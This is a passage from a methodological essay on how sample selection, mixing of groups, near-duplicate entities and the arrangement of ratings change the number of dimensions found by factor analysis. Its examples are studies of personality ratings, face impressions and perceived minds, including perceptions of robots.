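Restricting the range of a factor weakens the correlations among all of its items. In the earlier example, three items had loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor. If the factor's standard deviation is half its usual size in a sample, the loadings fall to 0.55, 0.44 and 0.35, and the correlations between the items fall from 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42 to 0.24, 0.19 and 0.15. A researcher with a small sample might easily miss this factor.

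### Liked and disliked people

Peabody and Goldberg measured these effects by having people rate different targets on the same 57 personality scales. At Swarthmore College, 126 students rated themselves, one of the peers they liked most, and one of those they liked least. Another 157 students, at the University of Oregon, rated only themselves. The table gives the percentage of total variance explained by each factor after varimax rotation.

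| People rated | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Intellect | Emotional stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self (Oregon) | 11 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Self (Swarthmore) | 9 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Liked peers | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Disliked peers | 11 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Liked and disliked peers together | 23 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Agreeableness accounts for 9% to 13% of the variance when the targets are all of one kind and for 23% when the analysis includes both liked and disliked peers. The last row only combines the ratings from the two rows above it, but its figure for agreeableness is about twice as high as either of theirs.

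The students rated liked peers about three points higher than disliked peers on the 1-to-9 scales for friendliness and kindness, but only 0.3 points separated the two kinds of peer on the scales for assertiveness. Combining the ratings of both kinds should therefore inflate the correlations among the agreeableness scales and barely change those involving assertiveness. The mixing formula, applied to the variances that Peabody and Goldberg report, fits the results closely. Among 14 agreeableness scales, the average correlation was .29 within each kind of peer and .59 in the combined data (predicted .60). Among four emotional stability scales, the average rose from .32 to .41 (predicted .43). Between the two sets of scales, it rose from .16 to .36 (predicted .38).

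The last of these increases explains why emotional stability shrank. Its scales came to correlate almost as highly with the agreeableness scales as with one another, and they loaded mainly on the agreeableness factor. This happened even though the contrast between the peers wasn't extreme. The people the students liked "least" got an average rating of 4.9, almost exactly neutral. Peabody and Goldberg had used the word "least" because many Americans won't admit to disliking anyone.

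Peabody and Goldberg use this result to reconcile older and newer research. In the early studies behind the Big Five, members of a group rated all the other members, whether they liked them or not. Many later studies used only self-ratings or ratings of a close friend. How important agreeableness appears therefore depends on whom the raters were comparing. The combined sample is suited to studying how people tell friends from enemies, and the sample of liked peers is suited to studying how friends differ.

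### Which loadings should survive

Even when correlations depend this much on the sample, factors can be compared across samples under some conditions. In *Notes on Factorial Invariance*, Meredith (1964) considered a parent population in which the common factor model holds, and subpopulations that a researcher selects from it. He showed that a single table of loadings describes how the items depend on the factors in every such subpopulation, provided that the researcher does not select directly on the items and the selection does not eliminate a factor's variation altogether.

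Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, later wrote the strictest version of the result as

$$\Sigma_s = \Lambda \Phi_s \Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

where $\Sigma_s$ holds the variances and covariances of the items in the selected group $s$. The loadings $\Lambda$ and the unique variances $\Psi$ have no subscript because they are the same in every group. Only $\Phi_s$, which holds the variances and covariances of the factors, changes. In the example of children and adults, each test depends on its own ability in the same way in the combined sample as in the separate groups, but the correlation between the abilities goes from 0 to 0.8.

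The loadings that stay the same are those in fixed units, which give the change in an item's raw score for a given change in the factor. Most dimensional studies analyze correlations, which rescales every item to a variance of 1 in each new sample. This rescaling lowered the loading in the restriction example from 0.8 to 0.55, even though the item depended on the factor exactly as before. The pattern of loadings hardly changed, as Tucker's congruence coefficient between the old and new loadings is above 0.99.

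Rotation can hide the invariance too. Peabody and Goldberg used varimax, which keeps factors uncorrelated, so a closer relationship between agreeableness and emotional stability could appear only as a change in the loadings. They describe the emotional stability factor in the combined data as, in effect, an "oblique satellite" of agreeableness, which is roughly how a change in $\Phi_s$ would look under that constraint. The same scales produced recognizable versions of five factors in all seven of their data sets, including two in which judges rated the meanings of trait words. But the average congruence between matching factors was about .75, below the usual minimum of .85 for fair similarity. It ranged from almost .90 for conscientiousness to about .60 for emotional stability.

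Selecting entities by their scores on the items themselves causes more serious problems. Suppose two tests are unrelated and normally distributed, and a researcher keeps only the entities whose total score is in the top half. Among those entities the tests correlate −0.47, because an entity with a low score on one test needed a high score on the other to be kept. Meredith proves that selection on any function of the item scores breaks the stronger forms of invariance. This result makes Kearns's worry about language models serious. If companies release only the models that do well on internal tests, and those tests resemble the published ones, the condition for invariance fails.

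Even without such selection, a difference between groups' average scores can create a factor. Meredith analyzed 12 cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men had taken at about age 53. With the two sexes combined, three factors did not fit well (*p* = .020), while four did (*p* = .109). Meredith calls the fourth factor "essentially uninterpretable unless one knows that it represents sex differences". After Meredith subtracted each sex's mean from its members' scores, three factors fit acceptably (*p* = .076).

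The men and women differed on some tests, such as card rotation, by more or less than their standing on the three shared factors would predict. If a group difference comes entirely through the shared factors, combining the groups changes only the variances of those factors and the correlations between them. If the difference also affects several items directly, those items correlate in a way the original factors don't explain, and the analysis needs another factor. Subtracting group means is a simple check, but it works only if the researcher knows which groups to separate.

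### How many dimensions do faces have?

Research on first impressions of faces shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of the entities from that of the items. In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) asked 55 students to write whatever came to mind about photographs of strangers, then sorted the answers into 14 common traits and added dominance. Another 327 participants rated the faces, with a separate group for each trait. The researchers dropped two traits because raters agreed too little on them, which left 13.

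The first principal component accounted for 63.3% of the variance and separated positive impressions from negative ones, so Oosterhof and Todorov called it valence. The second accounted for 18.3% and reflected dominance. The third had an eigenvalue below 1. Attractiveness correlated .81 with the valence component, so it did not form a separate dimension.

The 66 photographs were unusually uniform. They showed amateur actors between 20 and 30 years old with neutral expressions and gray T-shirts, and without glasses, earrings, facial hair or visible make-up. Oosterhof and Todorov considered whether these faces had biased the result. They found the same two dimensions in 300 computer-generated faces and concluded that the choice of faces made little difference. But they had also given the generated faces neutral expressions, so they did not test a wider range of expressions.

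*Social inferences from faces* (Sutherland, Oldmeadow and colleagues, 2013) used a wider range of faces. Its 1,000 photographs of white adults, half of men and half of women, came from the internet and varied in age, expression, pose, health, lighting and accessories. At least six people rated all the faces on each of 13 attributes. Parallel analysis and two other rules for choosing the number of factors gave three, and a fourth rule gave four. Two of the three factors resembled valence and dominance. Sutherland and colleagues named the other youthful-attractiveness. Its loadings, in absolute value, were 0.87 for both attractiveness and health and 0.71 for age. They suggest that earlier photographs had varied too little for this factor to emerge.

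Range restriction makes that explanation plausible, because age can hardly correlate with anything if every face is in its twenties. Sutherland and colleagues also held back half of the photographs to test the factor models, and in that half a three-factor model fit better than a two-factor one. The three-factor model still fit poorly by the usual standards. Its comparative fit index was .83, compared with .60 for the two-factor model, and researchers commonly ask for at least .90.

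The list of rated traits had changed as well as the photographs. The 2008 list included attractiveness but not age, health or babyfacedness, and the 2013 list included all four. On the 2008 list, attractiveness was like a single verbal test among arithmetic tests, so it could not have formed its own factor, however varied the faces were.

In *Four dimensions characterize attributions from faces using a representative set of English trait words*, Lin, Keles and Adolphs (2021) collected online ratings of 100 faces on 100 traits from 1,500 participants. All the faces were white, adult and neutral in expression, but Lin and colleagues chose them to differ as much as possible in structure. The full set of traits gave four factors: warmth, competence, femininity and youth. When they reanalyzed the ratings using only the 13 traits closest to the 2008 list, they got two factors, and with the 13 closest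 to the 2013 list, they got three. The faces were the same in all three analyses, so the choice of traits was enough to change the number of factors.

The third dimension appeared without smiles, odd camera angles or glasses, which weakens the case that varied photographs were responsible for it. The choice of faces may still matter, because faces chosen for their differences may vary more in apparent age than the 66 young actors did. Some of the trait matches were also loose, such as "happy" for the size of a smile. A cleaner test would use the 2013 list on the young actors and the 2008 list on the 1,000 varied photographs.

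Changing the faces in a study can also change the traits they are rated on, because researchers in this field often build their list of traits from what people write about the photographs. Illithova, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptual trait associations predict impressions of highly variable faces*, summarize studies in which spontaneous impressions of children's faces were mainly about niceness and shyness, and those of older adults' faces about sternness and confidence. They also analyzed ratings of 500 varied photographs on traits drawn from people's written descriptions. Like Sutherland and colleagues, they found dimensions of approachability and youthful-attractiveness, but their third dimension was capability rather than dominance.

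Illithova and colleagues also studied the traits without faces, by asking 147 people in Britain questions such as how likely a friendly person is to be nice. The first dimension in these answers had a rank correlation of .98 with the approachability dimension from the photographs, so this dimension at least does not seem to depend on a particular set of faces. The rest of the structure matched less well. It took five dimensions to account for 75% of the variation in the answers, but only three to account for 79% in the ratings of faces.

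*Understanding trait impressions from faces* argues that two to four dimensions account for about 70% to 80% of the variance in impressions, despite differences in faces, traits and methods. This is good evidence for a strong general tendency to see faces as more or less approachable, but weaker evidence about the total number of dimensions. Most of the studies used short lists of overlapping traits, typically 12 to 18 according to Lin and colleagues. Connor, Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained Descriptions of Facebook Profile Pictures Support High-Dimensional Models of Impression Formation*, avoided a fixed list by analyzing more than 300,000 free descriptions of 1,000 profile pictures. They favor more dimensions, but because they changed both the faces and the form of the answers, their result does not show how much the faces contributed.

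Adding raters does not solve this problem. *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?* (Jones, DeBruine and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 2008 method with 11,570 participants in 41 countries. The two dimensions generalized well under the original analysis, but much less when the researchers allowed dimensions to correlate. The study tested whether people in different regions judge faces alike, but not whether the dimensions hold for other kinds of faces. *Facial Impressions Are Predicted by the Structure of Group Stereotypes* (Xie, Flake and colleagues, 2021) reports that the impressions of 4,247 American adults varied with the race and gender of the people in the photographs. The relationships among their impressions also followed the relationships among their stereotypes. A sample of only white faces therefore leaves out variation that may affect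 the correlations, and a mixed sample may combine groups whose correlations differ.

### Near-copies among the entities

The number of entities in a study can be misleading if some are almost the same, such as several photographs of one person or several versions of a language model that a company trained from the same starting point. These near-copies make chance correlations larger and give one family's peculiarities too much influence. Near-copies among items, such as rewordings of a questionnaire statement, can instead create a factor.

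Suppose a study has $n$ entities in families of $m$, and that the scores of two members of the same family correlate $\rho$ (rho) on every item. For two items that are unrelated in the population, the correlation in the sample varies by chance as much as it would with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho^2}$$

independent entities. With 100 entities in 20 families of five and $\rho = 0.9$, the effective number is about 24. The standard error of a correlation is then about 0.21, where a researcher who counted 100 independent entities would expect 0.10.

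Parallel analysis has the same problem, because the rows of its random tables are all independent. For ten unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue in a random table averages about 1.6 with 100 rows but more than 2 with 24 rows. A researcher who compares the 100 related entities with 100 random rows may therefore keep factors that reflect only chance.

The effect of duplicate entities on the correlations themselves can be worse. If two items are uncorrelated across 80 independent entities, adding one entity that scores three standard deviations above the mean on both raises the correlation to about 0.10. Adding 20 copies of that entity instead raises it to 0.64. This is the mixing effect again, except that one of the groups is a single entity counted 20 times.

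Adding more members of the same families barely increases the effective number of entities. A sixth member for each of the 20 families would bring the total to 120 entities but leave the effective number at about 24. Adding one entity from each of 20 new families instead would raise the effective number to about 32.

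## How the arrangement of ratings changes the dimensions of mind

When people judge minds, each rating involves a person, an entity and a mental capacity, such as one respondent's view of how well a dog can feel pain. The ratings form a three-way block, but factor analysis needs a table of rows and columns. Researchers flatten the block in different ways, so the same ratings can produce different dimensions.

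Four research programs, whose designs have little in common, have reached three different answers about how many dimensions mind perception has. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found two, experience and agency. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) found three, called body, heart and mind. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also found three, under other names. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found one.

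| Study | Capacities | Entities | Who rated what | Table analyzed | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 18 | 13 | Each survey compared all entities on one capacity | Averages, one row per entity | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues | 40 | 2, later 21 | Each person rated one entity (two in one study) on all capacities | Individual answers, one row per person and entity | 3 |
| Malle | 28, 54 and 42 | 16, later 4 | Each person rated one entity on all capacities | Individual answers, one row per person | 3 |
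| Tzelios and colleagues | 6 or 9 | 40 or 43 | Each person rated all entities on all capacities | Averages, one row per entity | 1 |

### Averages and individual answers

Two capacities can correlate in these data for two reasons. Entities may differ, so that people credit dogs with more joy and more pain than they credit frogs. People may also disagree about the same entity, so that those who think a frog can feel joy also tend to think it can feel pain. If every row of the table is one person's answers about one entity, the covariances among the capacities contain both parts:

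$$\Sigma_{\text{all}} = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

$\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ holds the covariances of the entities' average ratings, and $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ holds the covariances of people's deviations from those averages. If the researcher averages the ratings over many people before the analysis, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ almost disappears.

Suppose people rate entities on nine capacities, three each for body, heart and mind. Across entities, every pair of capacities correlates at 0.9. Among people who judge the same entity, capacities of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and capacities of different kinds are uncorrelated. Differences between entities and differences between raters each supply half of the variance. In a table of individual answers, capacities of the same kind then correlate at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the others correlate at 0.45. The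 first three eigenvalues are 5.2, 1.15 and 1.15, so a researcher who keeps those above 1 reports three dimensions. If the same ratings are averaged for each entity, every correlation is 0.9. The first eigenvalue is then 8.2 and the others are 0.1, so the researcher reports one dimension.

### Thirteen characters

In Gray and colleagues' online study, people completed 2,399 surveys. Each survey covered a single capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one of six personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The 13 characters were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot called Kismet, and the respondent. The capacity surveys showed all 78 possible pairs of characters and asked which one in each pair had more of the capacity.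 The researchers averaged these answers into one score per character and capacity, then analyzed the resulting table of 13 characters by 18 capacities.

Most respondents completed only one survey, so there is almost no data on whether a person who sees joy in a frog also sees pain in it. The analysis therefore had to use averages across respondents. With about 100 respondents per survey, these averages were fairly precise, but they still covered only 13 entities.

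The first component explained 88% of the variance (eigenvalue 15.85), and the second explained 8% (eigenvalue 1.46). After varimax rotation, hunger, fear and pain had the highest loadings on experience, and self-control, morality and memory had the highest on agency. Many other capacities loaded on both. Consciousness and pride, for example, each loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency (*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007).

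The second component passes the rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1, but it would fail ordinary parallel analysis. In a random table with 13 rows and 18 columns, the 12 nonzero eigenvalues add up to 18, and the second largest is usually about 3. That test is too strict here because the first component is so large that the other eigenvalues add up to only 2.15. The second component accounts for 68% of this remainder, while the largest component of a random table accounts for about a quarter of its variance, so there is probably a real second pattern among these 13 characters.

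The second dimension also helped Gray and colleagues account for a difference between moral judgments that a single scale from less mind to more mind would not capture. Ratings of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Ratings of how painful respondents would find it to harm the character correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency.

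With so few rows, however, one unusual character can have a large effect. Suppose two capacities correlate at 0.95 across 12 characters, and the researcher adds a thirteenth that is two standard deviations above average on the first capacity and two below on the second. The correlation drops to 0.49. God could have a similar effect here, because respondents saw God as having much agency and little experience. Repeating the analysis without God would be an easy way to check.

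Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016) argue in *Varieties of experience* that a table of 13 rows and 18 columns could not be expected to yield much more than one dimension. The table can in principle hold up to 12, so their argument concerns reliability rather than a hard limit, but it is a fair warning against treating two dimensions as the maximum.

### A beetle, a robot and a stapler

Weisman and colleagues object mainly to the task. People who rank characters by joy may produce much the same order as others who rank them by pain, but this doesn't show that anyone considers joy and pain closely related. To study how people group the capacities, the researchers asked each participant about many capacities of one entity.

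In their first study, 405 American adults saw a photograph of either a beetle or a humanoid robot and rated it on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). The researchers picked these two because people disagree about them. Nearly everyone would give an adult human the top score on everything, which leaves no variation to analyze. A second study repeated the first with 406 people. In a third, participants rated the beetle and the robot side by side. In a fourth, each of 431 people rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult.

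The paper gives two sizes for the third study's sample, 200 and 400. The correct figure is almost certainly 200. Every demographic count for that study is even, as if each person had been counted twice, and The Stanford Daily's *Psychologists explore how people conceive of human experience* (2017) gives a total of 1,400 people for all four studies, which fits only if the third had 200.

All four studies gave three factors. Hunger, pain, tiredness and fear loaded highly on body. Embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong loaded highly on heart. Remembering, seeing, hearing and making choices loaded mainly on mind. Gray's distinction groups these items differently, since telling right from wrong and remembering were both markers of agency.

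The rows of these tables combine people who rated different entities, so the factors still partly reflect how the entities differ. For example, "doing computations" loaded −0.73 on the body factor in the first study, because people credit robots with computation and beetles with hunger. With 21 entities, that loading shrank to −0.40, and its main loading was 0.51 on heart. The loading of "recognizing someone" on the body factor went from −0.28 to 0.43. Among the 21 entities, most of those that recognize people are animals and humans, though a robot may recognize people without having a body that gets hungry.

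Published loadings for the first and fourth studies give Tucker congruence coefficients of 0.92 for body, 0.96 for heart and 0.92 for mind. That is good agreement for such different sets of entities, though some capacities moved from one factor to another. Feeling love, joy and happiness loaded mainly on heart in the first study and mainly on body in the fourth. Weisman and colleagues also report that the first factor's eigenvalue before rotation was higher with the 21 entities (22.8) than with the beetle and the robot (15.4). This is another example of the mixing effect, since staplers and adults differ on almost every capacity.

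Weisman and colleagues first planned to analyze the beetle and the robot separately. They later decided that this plan was flawed, because a separate analysis can only find capacities on which people disagree about that one entity, so it would miss any difference between beetles and robots. When they ran the separate analyses anyway, the most reliable result was a division between emotional and perceptual experience. The distinct body factor may therefore depend heavily on the contrast between an animal and a machine.

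### Changing only the capacities

The longer list of capacities could explain the difference between two factors and three. To test this, Weisman and colleagues ran two more studies with Gray's characters and pairwise comparisons. One used the original 18 capacities with 248 adults, and the other used the new list of 40 with 549 adults. As in the original study, each participant considered only one capacity, and the researchers analyzed averages for the 13 characters.

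Both studies found two dimensions, experience and agency. With the original 18 capacities, the published loadings give a congruence of 0.99 between the old and new versions of each dimension. The mismatched pairs have clearly lower congruence (0.87 and 0.81), but these values are still fairly high because all these loadings are positive.

Gray's two dimensions were just as balanced as the two that Weisman and colleagues found. Weisman and colleagues noticed an apparent discrepancy, since their dimensions accounted for 42% and 39% of the variance and Gray's for 88% and 8%, but Gray's figures describe the components before rotation. Squaring and averaging the rotated loadings gives about 48% for each of Gray's dimensions.

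The match was looser with 40 capacities. Telling right from wrong had the highest loading on the first dimension (0.95), which fits agency, but feeling disrespected (0.80) and seeing things (0.71) also loaded on it. Having thoughts moved to the experience side. Weisman and colleagues describe the first dimension as "something close to agency", which seems to overstate the match a little.

This control shows that a longer list of capacities is not enough to produce body, heart and mind. But it doesn't show which part of the procedure matters, because this study differed from the four with individual ratings in three ways. Participants compared pairs instead of rating single entities, the researchers analyzed averages instead of individual answers, and the list of entities was different. Weisman and colleagues attribute the result to the first two combined. To separate these two, one could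 average the fourth study's ratings for each of the 21 entities and analyze the averages. If two dimensions appeared, averaging alone could explain the change.

The control also leaves out the combination of Gray's original capacities with individual ratings, but studies of robots provide some evidence about it. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, ratings of the 18 capacities after a game gave two factors that resembled experience and agency, except that morality moved to experience. In the first experiment of *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ratings of a robot called George gave three components. The third combined morality with understanding emotions, which is only part of what Weisman's heart factor covers. Individual ratings of Gray's list therefore sometimes produce a third dimension.

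### Three dimensions under other names

Malle expanded Gray's list of capacities where it seemed to cover too little, splitting "thought" into four capacities (believing, knowing, deliberating and reasoning), splitting morality into four, and adding perception. Malle also dropped personality, consciousness and embarrassment, which had loaded on both of Gray's dimensions. The resulting list had 28 capacities. Each of 148 students rated one of 16 agents, including a rabbit, a robot, a city council and a large company.

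Parallel analysis of the individual answers gave three components. Affect included hunger, pain, anger and joy. Moral and Mental Regulation included having values, feeling shame, deliberating and choosing. Reality Interaction included perceiving, remembering, knowing and communicating. Gray's agency dimension had split into the last two components, which correlated at 0.42 when Malle allowed the components to correlate.

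Malle also found three components when 415 adults rated an average adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities, and when 304 rated an adult, a two-year-old or one of two robots on 42. The extra perception and morality items probably helped the third component emerge, as the extra verbal tests did for the verbal factor. But Weisman's control had plenty of perception items and still gave two dimensions. Getting three seems to require both a broad list of capacities and a table of individual answers.

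Malle matches the three components to Weisman's factors: Affect to body, Moral and Mental Regulation to heart, and Reality Interaction to mind. Their disagreement is mostly about names. Malle considers "body" misleading because almost half of the strongest items on that factor are basic emotions such as anger and calm. The heart factor includes moral capacities and self-restraint as well as feelings.

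Two of Malle's decisions make the agreement weaker evidence than it seems. For the study with 42 capacities, Malle preferred items that had loaded clearly on one component in at least two earlier data sets. Selecting items this way tends to reproduce the earlier components, as with Norman's 20 personality scales. Malle also excluded people whose answers spanned no more than one point of the eight-point scale. Many of them were probably careless, but some may sincerely have thought that an adult has every capacity on the list. Excluding them weakens any general factor.

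### Forty entities and one dimension

Tzelios and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had included too few entities. Their 40 entities were 14 kinds of humans, 12 animals and 14 other things, such as a rock, a chair, a tree, a cyclone, Google, a court of law, God and Apple's voice assistant Siri. One study added an immigrant, a robber and an identity thief. Across four studies, 270 students each rated every entity on every capacity. Because this required so many ratings, the researchers used only nine capacities in the first study and six in the others, which still meant at least 240 ratings per student.

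Tzelios and colleagues could have analyzed the individual answers in these data, but they averaged over the students before counting dimensions, as Gray had. Their main table therefore had 40 or 43 rows and six or nine columns. The first component accounted for 80% to 85% of the variance.

They then applied nine rules for choosing the number of components and repeated each analysis on 500 resamples of the students. Almost all the results favored one dimension, except that a rule based on *t* tests favored two in the first study and, by a small margin, in the second. Resampling shows that other students like these would probably have given the same result, but it can't show whether other entities or capacities would have, because every resample contained the same ones.

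The short list of capacities makes a second dimension hard to find. In one of the six-item studies, the first component accounted for 83.3% of the total variance of 6. That left 1.0 for the other five components together, so none of them could realistically exceed 1, the threshold for keeping a component. Gray's second component passed this threshold with about 8% of the variance because there were 18 items, which gave it a value of 1.46. With six items, the same share would be 0.48.

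That comparison needs a correction because a component's share also depends on which items the researcher keeps. Three of the six capacities in the largest study (memory, self-control and morality) are strong markers of Gray's agency, and the other three (hunger, fear and pleasure) are markers of experience. The study omits the items that belong to both. Gray's published loadings imply that, for the original 13 characters, these six items alone would produce components with eigenvalues of about 4.57 and 1.23, or 76% and 21% of the variance. In the study with 43 entities, the first component accounted for 79.7%, leaving 20.3% for all the others. The two sets of averages may be much more alike than "one dimension" and "two dimensions" suggest.

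*Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference abstract by Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau, reports that a forced two-factor solution roughly matched agency and experience, but the second eigenvalue was below 1 and the model fit poorly. The researchers take this as evidence against using two dimensions for a wide range of entities. The result is better evidence that the second dimension is small in averages of this kind.

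Rocks, chairs and dead people may also have strengthened the first dimension. By the mixing formula, if a quarter of the entities lie three standard deviations below the rest on every capacity, a correlation of 0.4 among the rest rises to 0.78 in the full set. Institutions could have weakened the first dimension, since people may think that Google or a court can remember things but not feel hunger. The net effect is hard to guess, but the data are public, so a researcher could remove the inert objects, then the institutions, and see how the second component changes.

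### Animals only, and people in five countries

*Into the Animal Mind* (Callahan, Satterfield and Zhao, 2021) reports how 2,342 people in the United States perceived 36 wildlife species. According to Tzelios and colleagues, the ratings covered 40 capacities and gave two factors: an emotive one that included guilt, shame and imagination, and a cognitive one that included intelligence, problem-solving and helping members of the same species.

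Callahan's list of capacities was as long as Weisman's, so its length can't explain the missing third factor. The two studies did use different capacities and different entities. Every animal has a body that needs food, so people have little reason to rate species differently on hunger. This range restriction would hide a body factor even if people have a clear idea of one. Callahan's emotive factor is more like Weisman's heart than Gray's experience, whose best markers were hunger, fear and pain.

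Weisman later worked with researchers in several countries to vary the people instead. They asked 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu about 23 capacities of humans, animals such as beetles, and other things. In all five countries, both adults and children separated cognitive abilities from bodily sensations. Social and emotional abilities were less consistent, and belonged with the body, with the mind or in a third category depending on the group. So the third factor in Weisman's earlier work depends partly on who does the rating, as well as on how the researcher arranges the ratings.

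### What failed, and what was never repeated

A replication repeats a study's design with new participants, while a test of generalization changes the design to see whether the conclusion still holds. Gray's result has been replicated. New participants, recruited a decade later through a different website, compared the same characters on the same capacities, and their answers produced almost the same loadings. No study described here copied Gray's design and failed to find two dimensions.

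The result from Tzelios and colleagues, like Weisman's four studies, counts against the broader claim, common in later research, that experience and agency are the two components of perceived mind whatever entities and capacities are studied. It doesn't show that Gray's finding was a fluke, because Tzelios and colleagues changed the entities, the list of capacities, the response scale and the participants.

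Even the broader claim has some support. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, had people place targets on scales between opposites instead of rating the targets' capacities, and found dimensions of emotion and intelligence that corresponded to experience and agency. McMurtrie (2023), in *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, used factor analysis on data from 181 participants and also found two dimensions. *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* found the familiar two factors when participants judged the minds of groups, but a third factor, recognizing others, appeared when they judged individual members.

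### Do the structures answer different questions?

Weisman and colleagues suggest that both frameworks may be right. Experience and agency could describe how people compare beings, as when they decide whether a dog or an infant is more like an adult. Body, heart and mind could describe how people organize mental capacities, which matters when they learn that an unfamiliar animal feels pain and wonder whether it also feels fear.

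This distinction is sensible and explains the control study's result, but it doesn't explain why Gray and Tzelios reported different numbers of dimensions when both studied how entities differ. The same question can therefore have more than one answer. Weisman's tables also don't isolate the second question, since they mix disagreement about an entity with differences between entities. Subtracting each entity's average from its ratings would remove the differences between entities, much as Meredith subtracted the averages of men and women from their test scores.

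The remaining correlations would still be across people, and these can arise even if no one groups capacities in that way. Some participants give generous ratings to everything, which makes all capacities correlate. Some may take "sensing temperatures" to mean having a thermometer, while others take it to mean feeling warm. The first group would also be more likely to say that a robot can see, so ratings of the two capacities would correlate.

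A more direct method is to tell people that an entity has one capacity and ask whether it has another. In earlier experiments that Weisman and colleagues describe, adults and young children who learned that an unknown entity had either emotions or perception did not strongly infer that it had the other. This result supports separating emotions from perception within Gray's experience dimension, and it doesn't depend on averages or factor analysis. Researchers have not extended the method to all 40 capacities, which would be a large undertaking because there are 1,560 ordered pairs.

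### The missing crossed study

None of these studies has had the same people rate a long list of entities on every item in a long list of capacities. Tzelios and colleagues recommend roughly this, using their own set of entities and the capacities from Weisman's and Callahan's lists. A researcher could then analyze the same ratings as averages for each entity, as individual answers, and as each person's deviations from the averages. They could repeat all three analyses without the inert objects, without God, or with only Gray's 18 capacities. Having some participants make pairwise comparisons would show whether the response format has a separate effect.

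The main obstacle is participants' time. In Weisman's first study, people took a median of 2.7 minutes to rate one entity on 40 capacities, so rating 40 entities would take about an hour and 50 minutes. That is too long for one sitting, but participants could rate the entities over several sittings, or each could rate a random selection of them.

A smaller version is already possible with public data from the first study by Tzelios and colleagues, in which 37 students rated 40 entities on nine capacities. These include hunger and pain for body, morality and self-control for heart, and memory and perception for mind. Without averaging, the data would form a table of 1,480 rows, one for each student's ratings of each entity, and a researcher could check whether the single dimension still appears.

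## Which robots and chatbots stand for AI in studies of perceived minds

The only machine among Gray's 13 characters was Kismet, an expressive robot head from the 1990s. According to Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, respondents placed it between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about level with a dead person on experience.

Later authors often generalize the result for Kismet to a whole category. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* (2026), a study of edible gelatin objects that behave like agents, describes it as a result about "robots". *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) extends it to machines in general, which people supposedly credit with some agency but hardly any experience. Replacing the category with the robot's name, as Wells and Windschitl recommend, narrows the finding to Kismet. The general claim needs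 evidence from other machines, and some now exists.

### Robots that exist only in a description

Many later studies also used a single robot, often an imaginary one. In Malle's first study, the robot was "the most advanced robot in 2050", so respondents had to imagine much of what it was like. The robot George, from *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, existed only as a paragraph of text. George could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear in one version of the paragraph and had no emotional abilities in the other.

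In a pretest with 75 people, the emotional George scored 3.25 out of 7 for the capacity to feel, and the unemotional George scored 1.48. Their scores for thinking and acting, 4.24 and 3.90, did not differ significantly. The gap between the two kinds of capacity was therefore about 1.0 for the emotional George and 2.4 for the unemotional one. A researcher who had written only one of the two paragraphs would have reported that people see a modest gap in robots, or a large one, depending on the paragraph.

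The number of components also varied for George. The first experiment produced three, and the researchers then restricted the analysis to two. The second experiment, with 677 people and a slightly reworded story, produced two without that restriction.

### Capacities people want in a robot

Malle also asked which capacities people would *want* a robot to have. In two studies of about 100 people each, participants considered the most advanced home robot they could imagine, one that looks after children or older adults and does the chores. They rated 60 capacities in the first study and 41 in the second. Parallel analysis suggested three or four components in the first and two or three in the second, and Malle settled on three for both. These resembled the components from the earlier studies, except that the affect component contained only negative states, while positive social emotions were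 grouped with the moral capacities.

Malle's last study used the same 42 capacities to ask both what robots can do and what people would like them to do. When 304 people judged what two kinds of human and two kinds of robot can do, the analysis gave the usual three components, which explained 71.1% of the variance. Another 159 people said what they would like a home or military robot to be able to do. Parallel analysis again suggested three components, but these explained only 51.7% of the variance and mixed items that had separated in every earlier study. Malle could interpret the result only by using five components, each explaining between 10.6% and 13.2% of the variance. Affect split into a negative component (anger, stress, pain) and a positive one (happiness, gratitude, friendship). Moral capacities and social understanding formed separate components, and the fifth was the familiar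 Reality Interaction.

The change of question could explain the split in affect. Someone who believes a machine can be happy will probably believe it can be afraid, but people can sensibly want a cheerful home robot that never gets angry. However, the targets also changed. Some people in the first group rated humans, who differ from robots on nearly every emotion, so all the emotion items correlate. The second group rated only robots. By the mixing formula, removing the humans could have weakened these correlations, and with them the affect component, even if the question had stayed the same.

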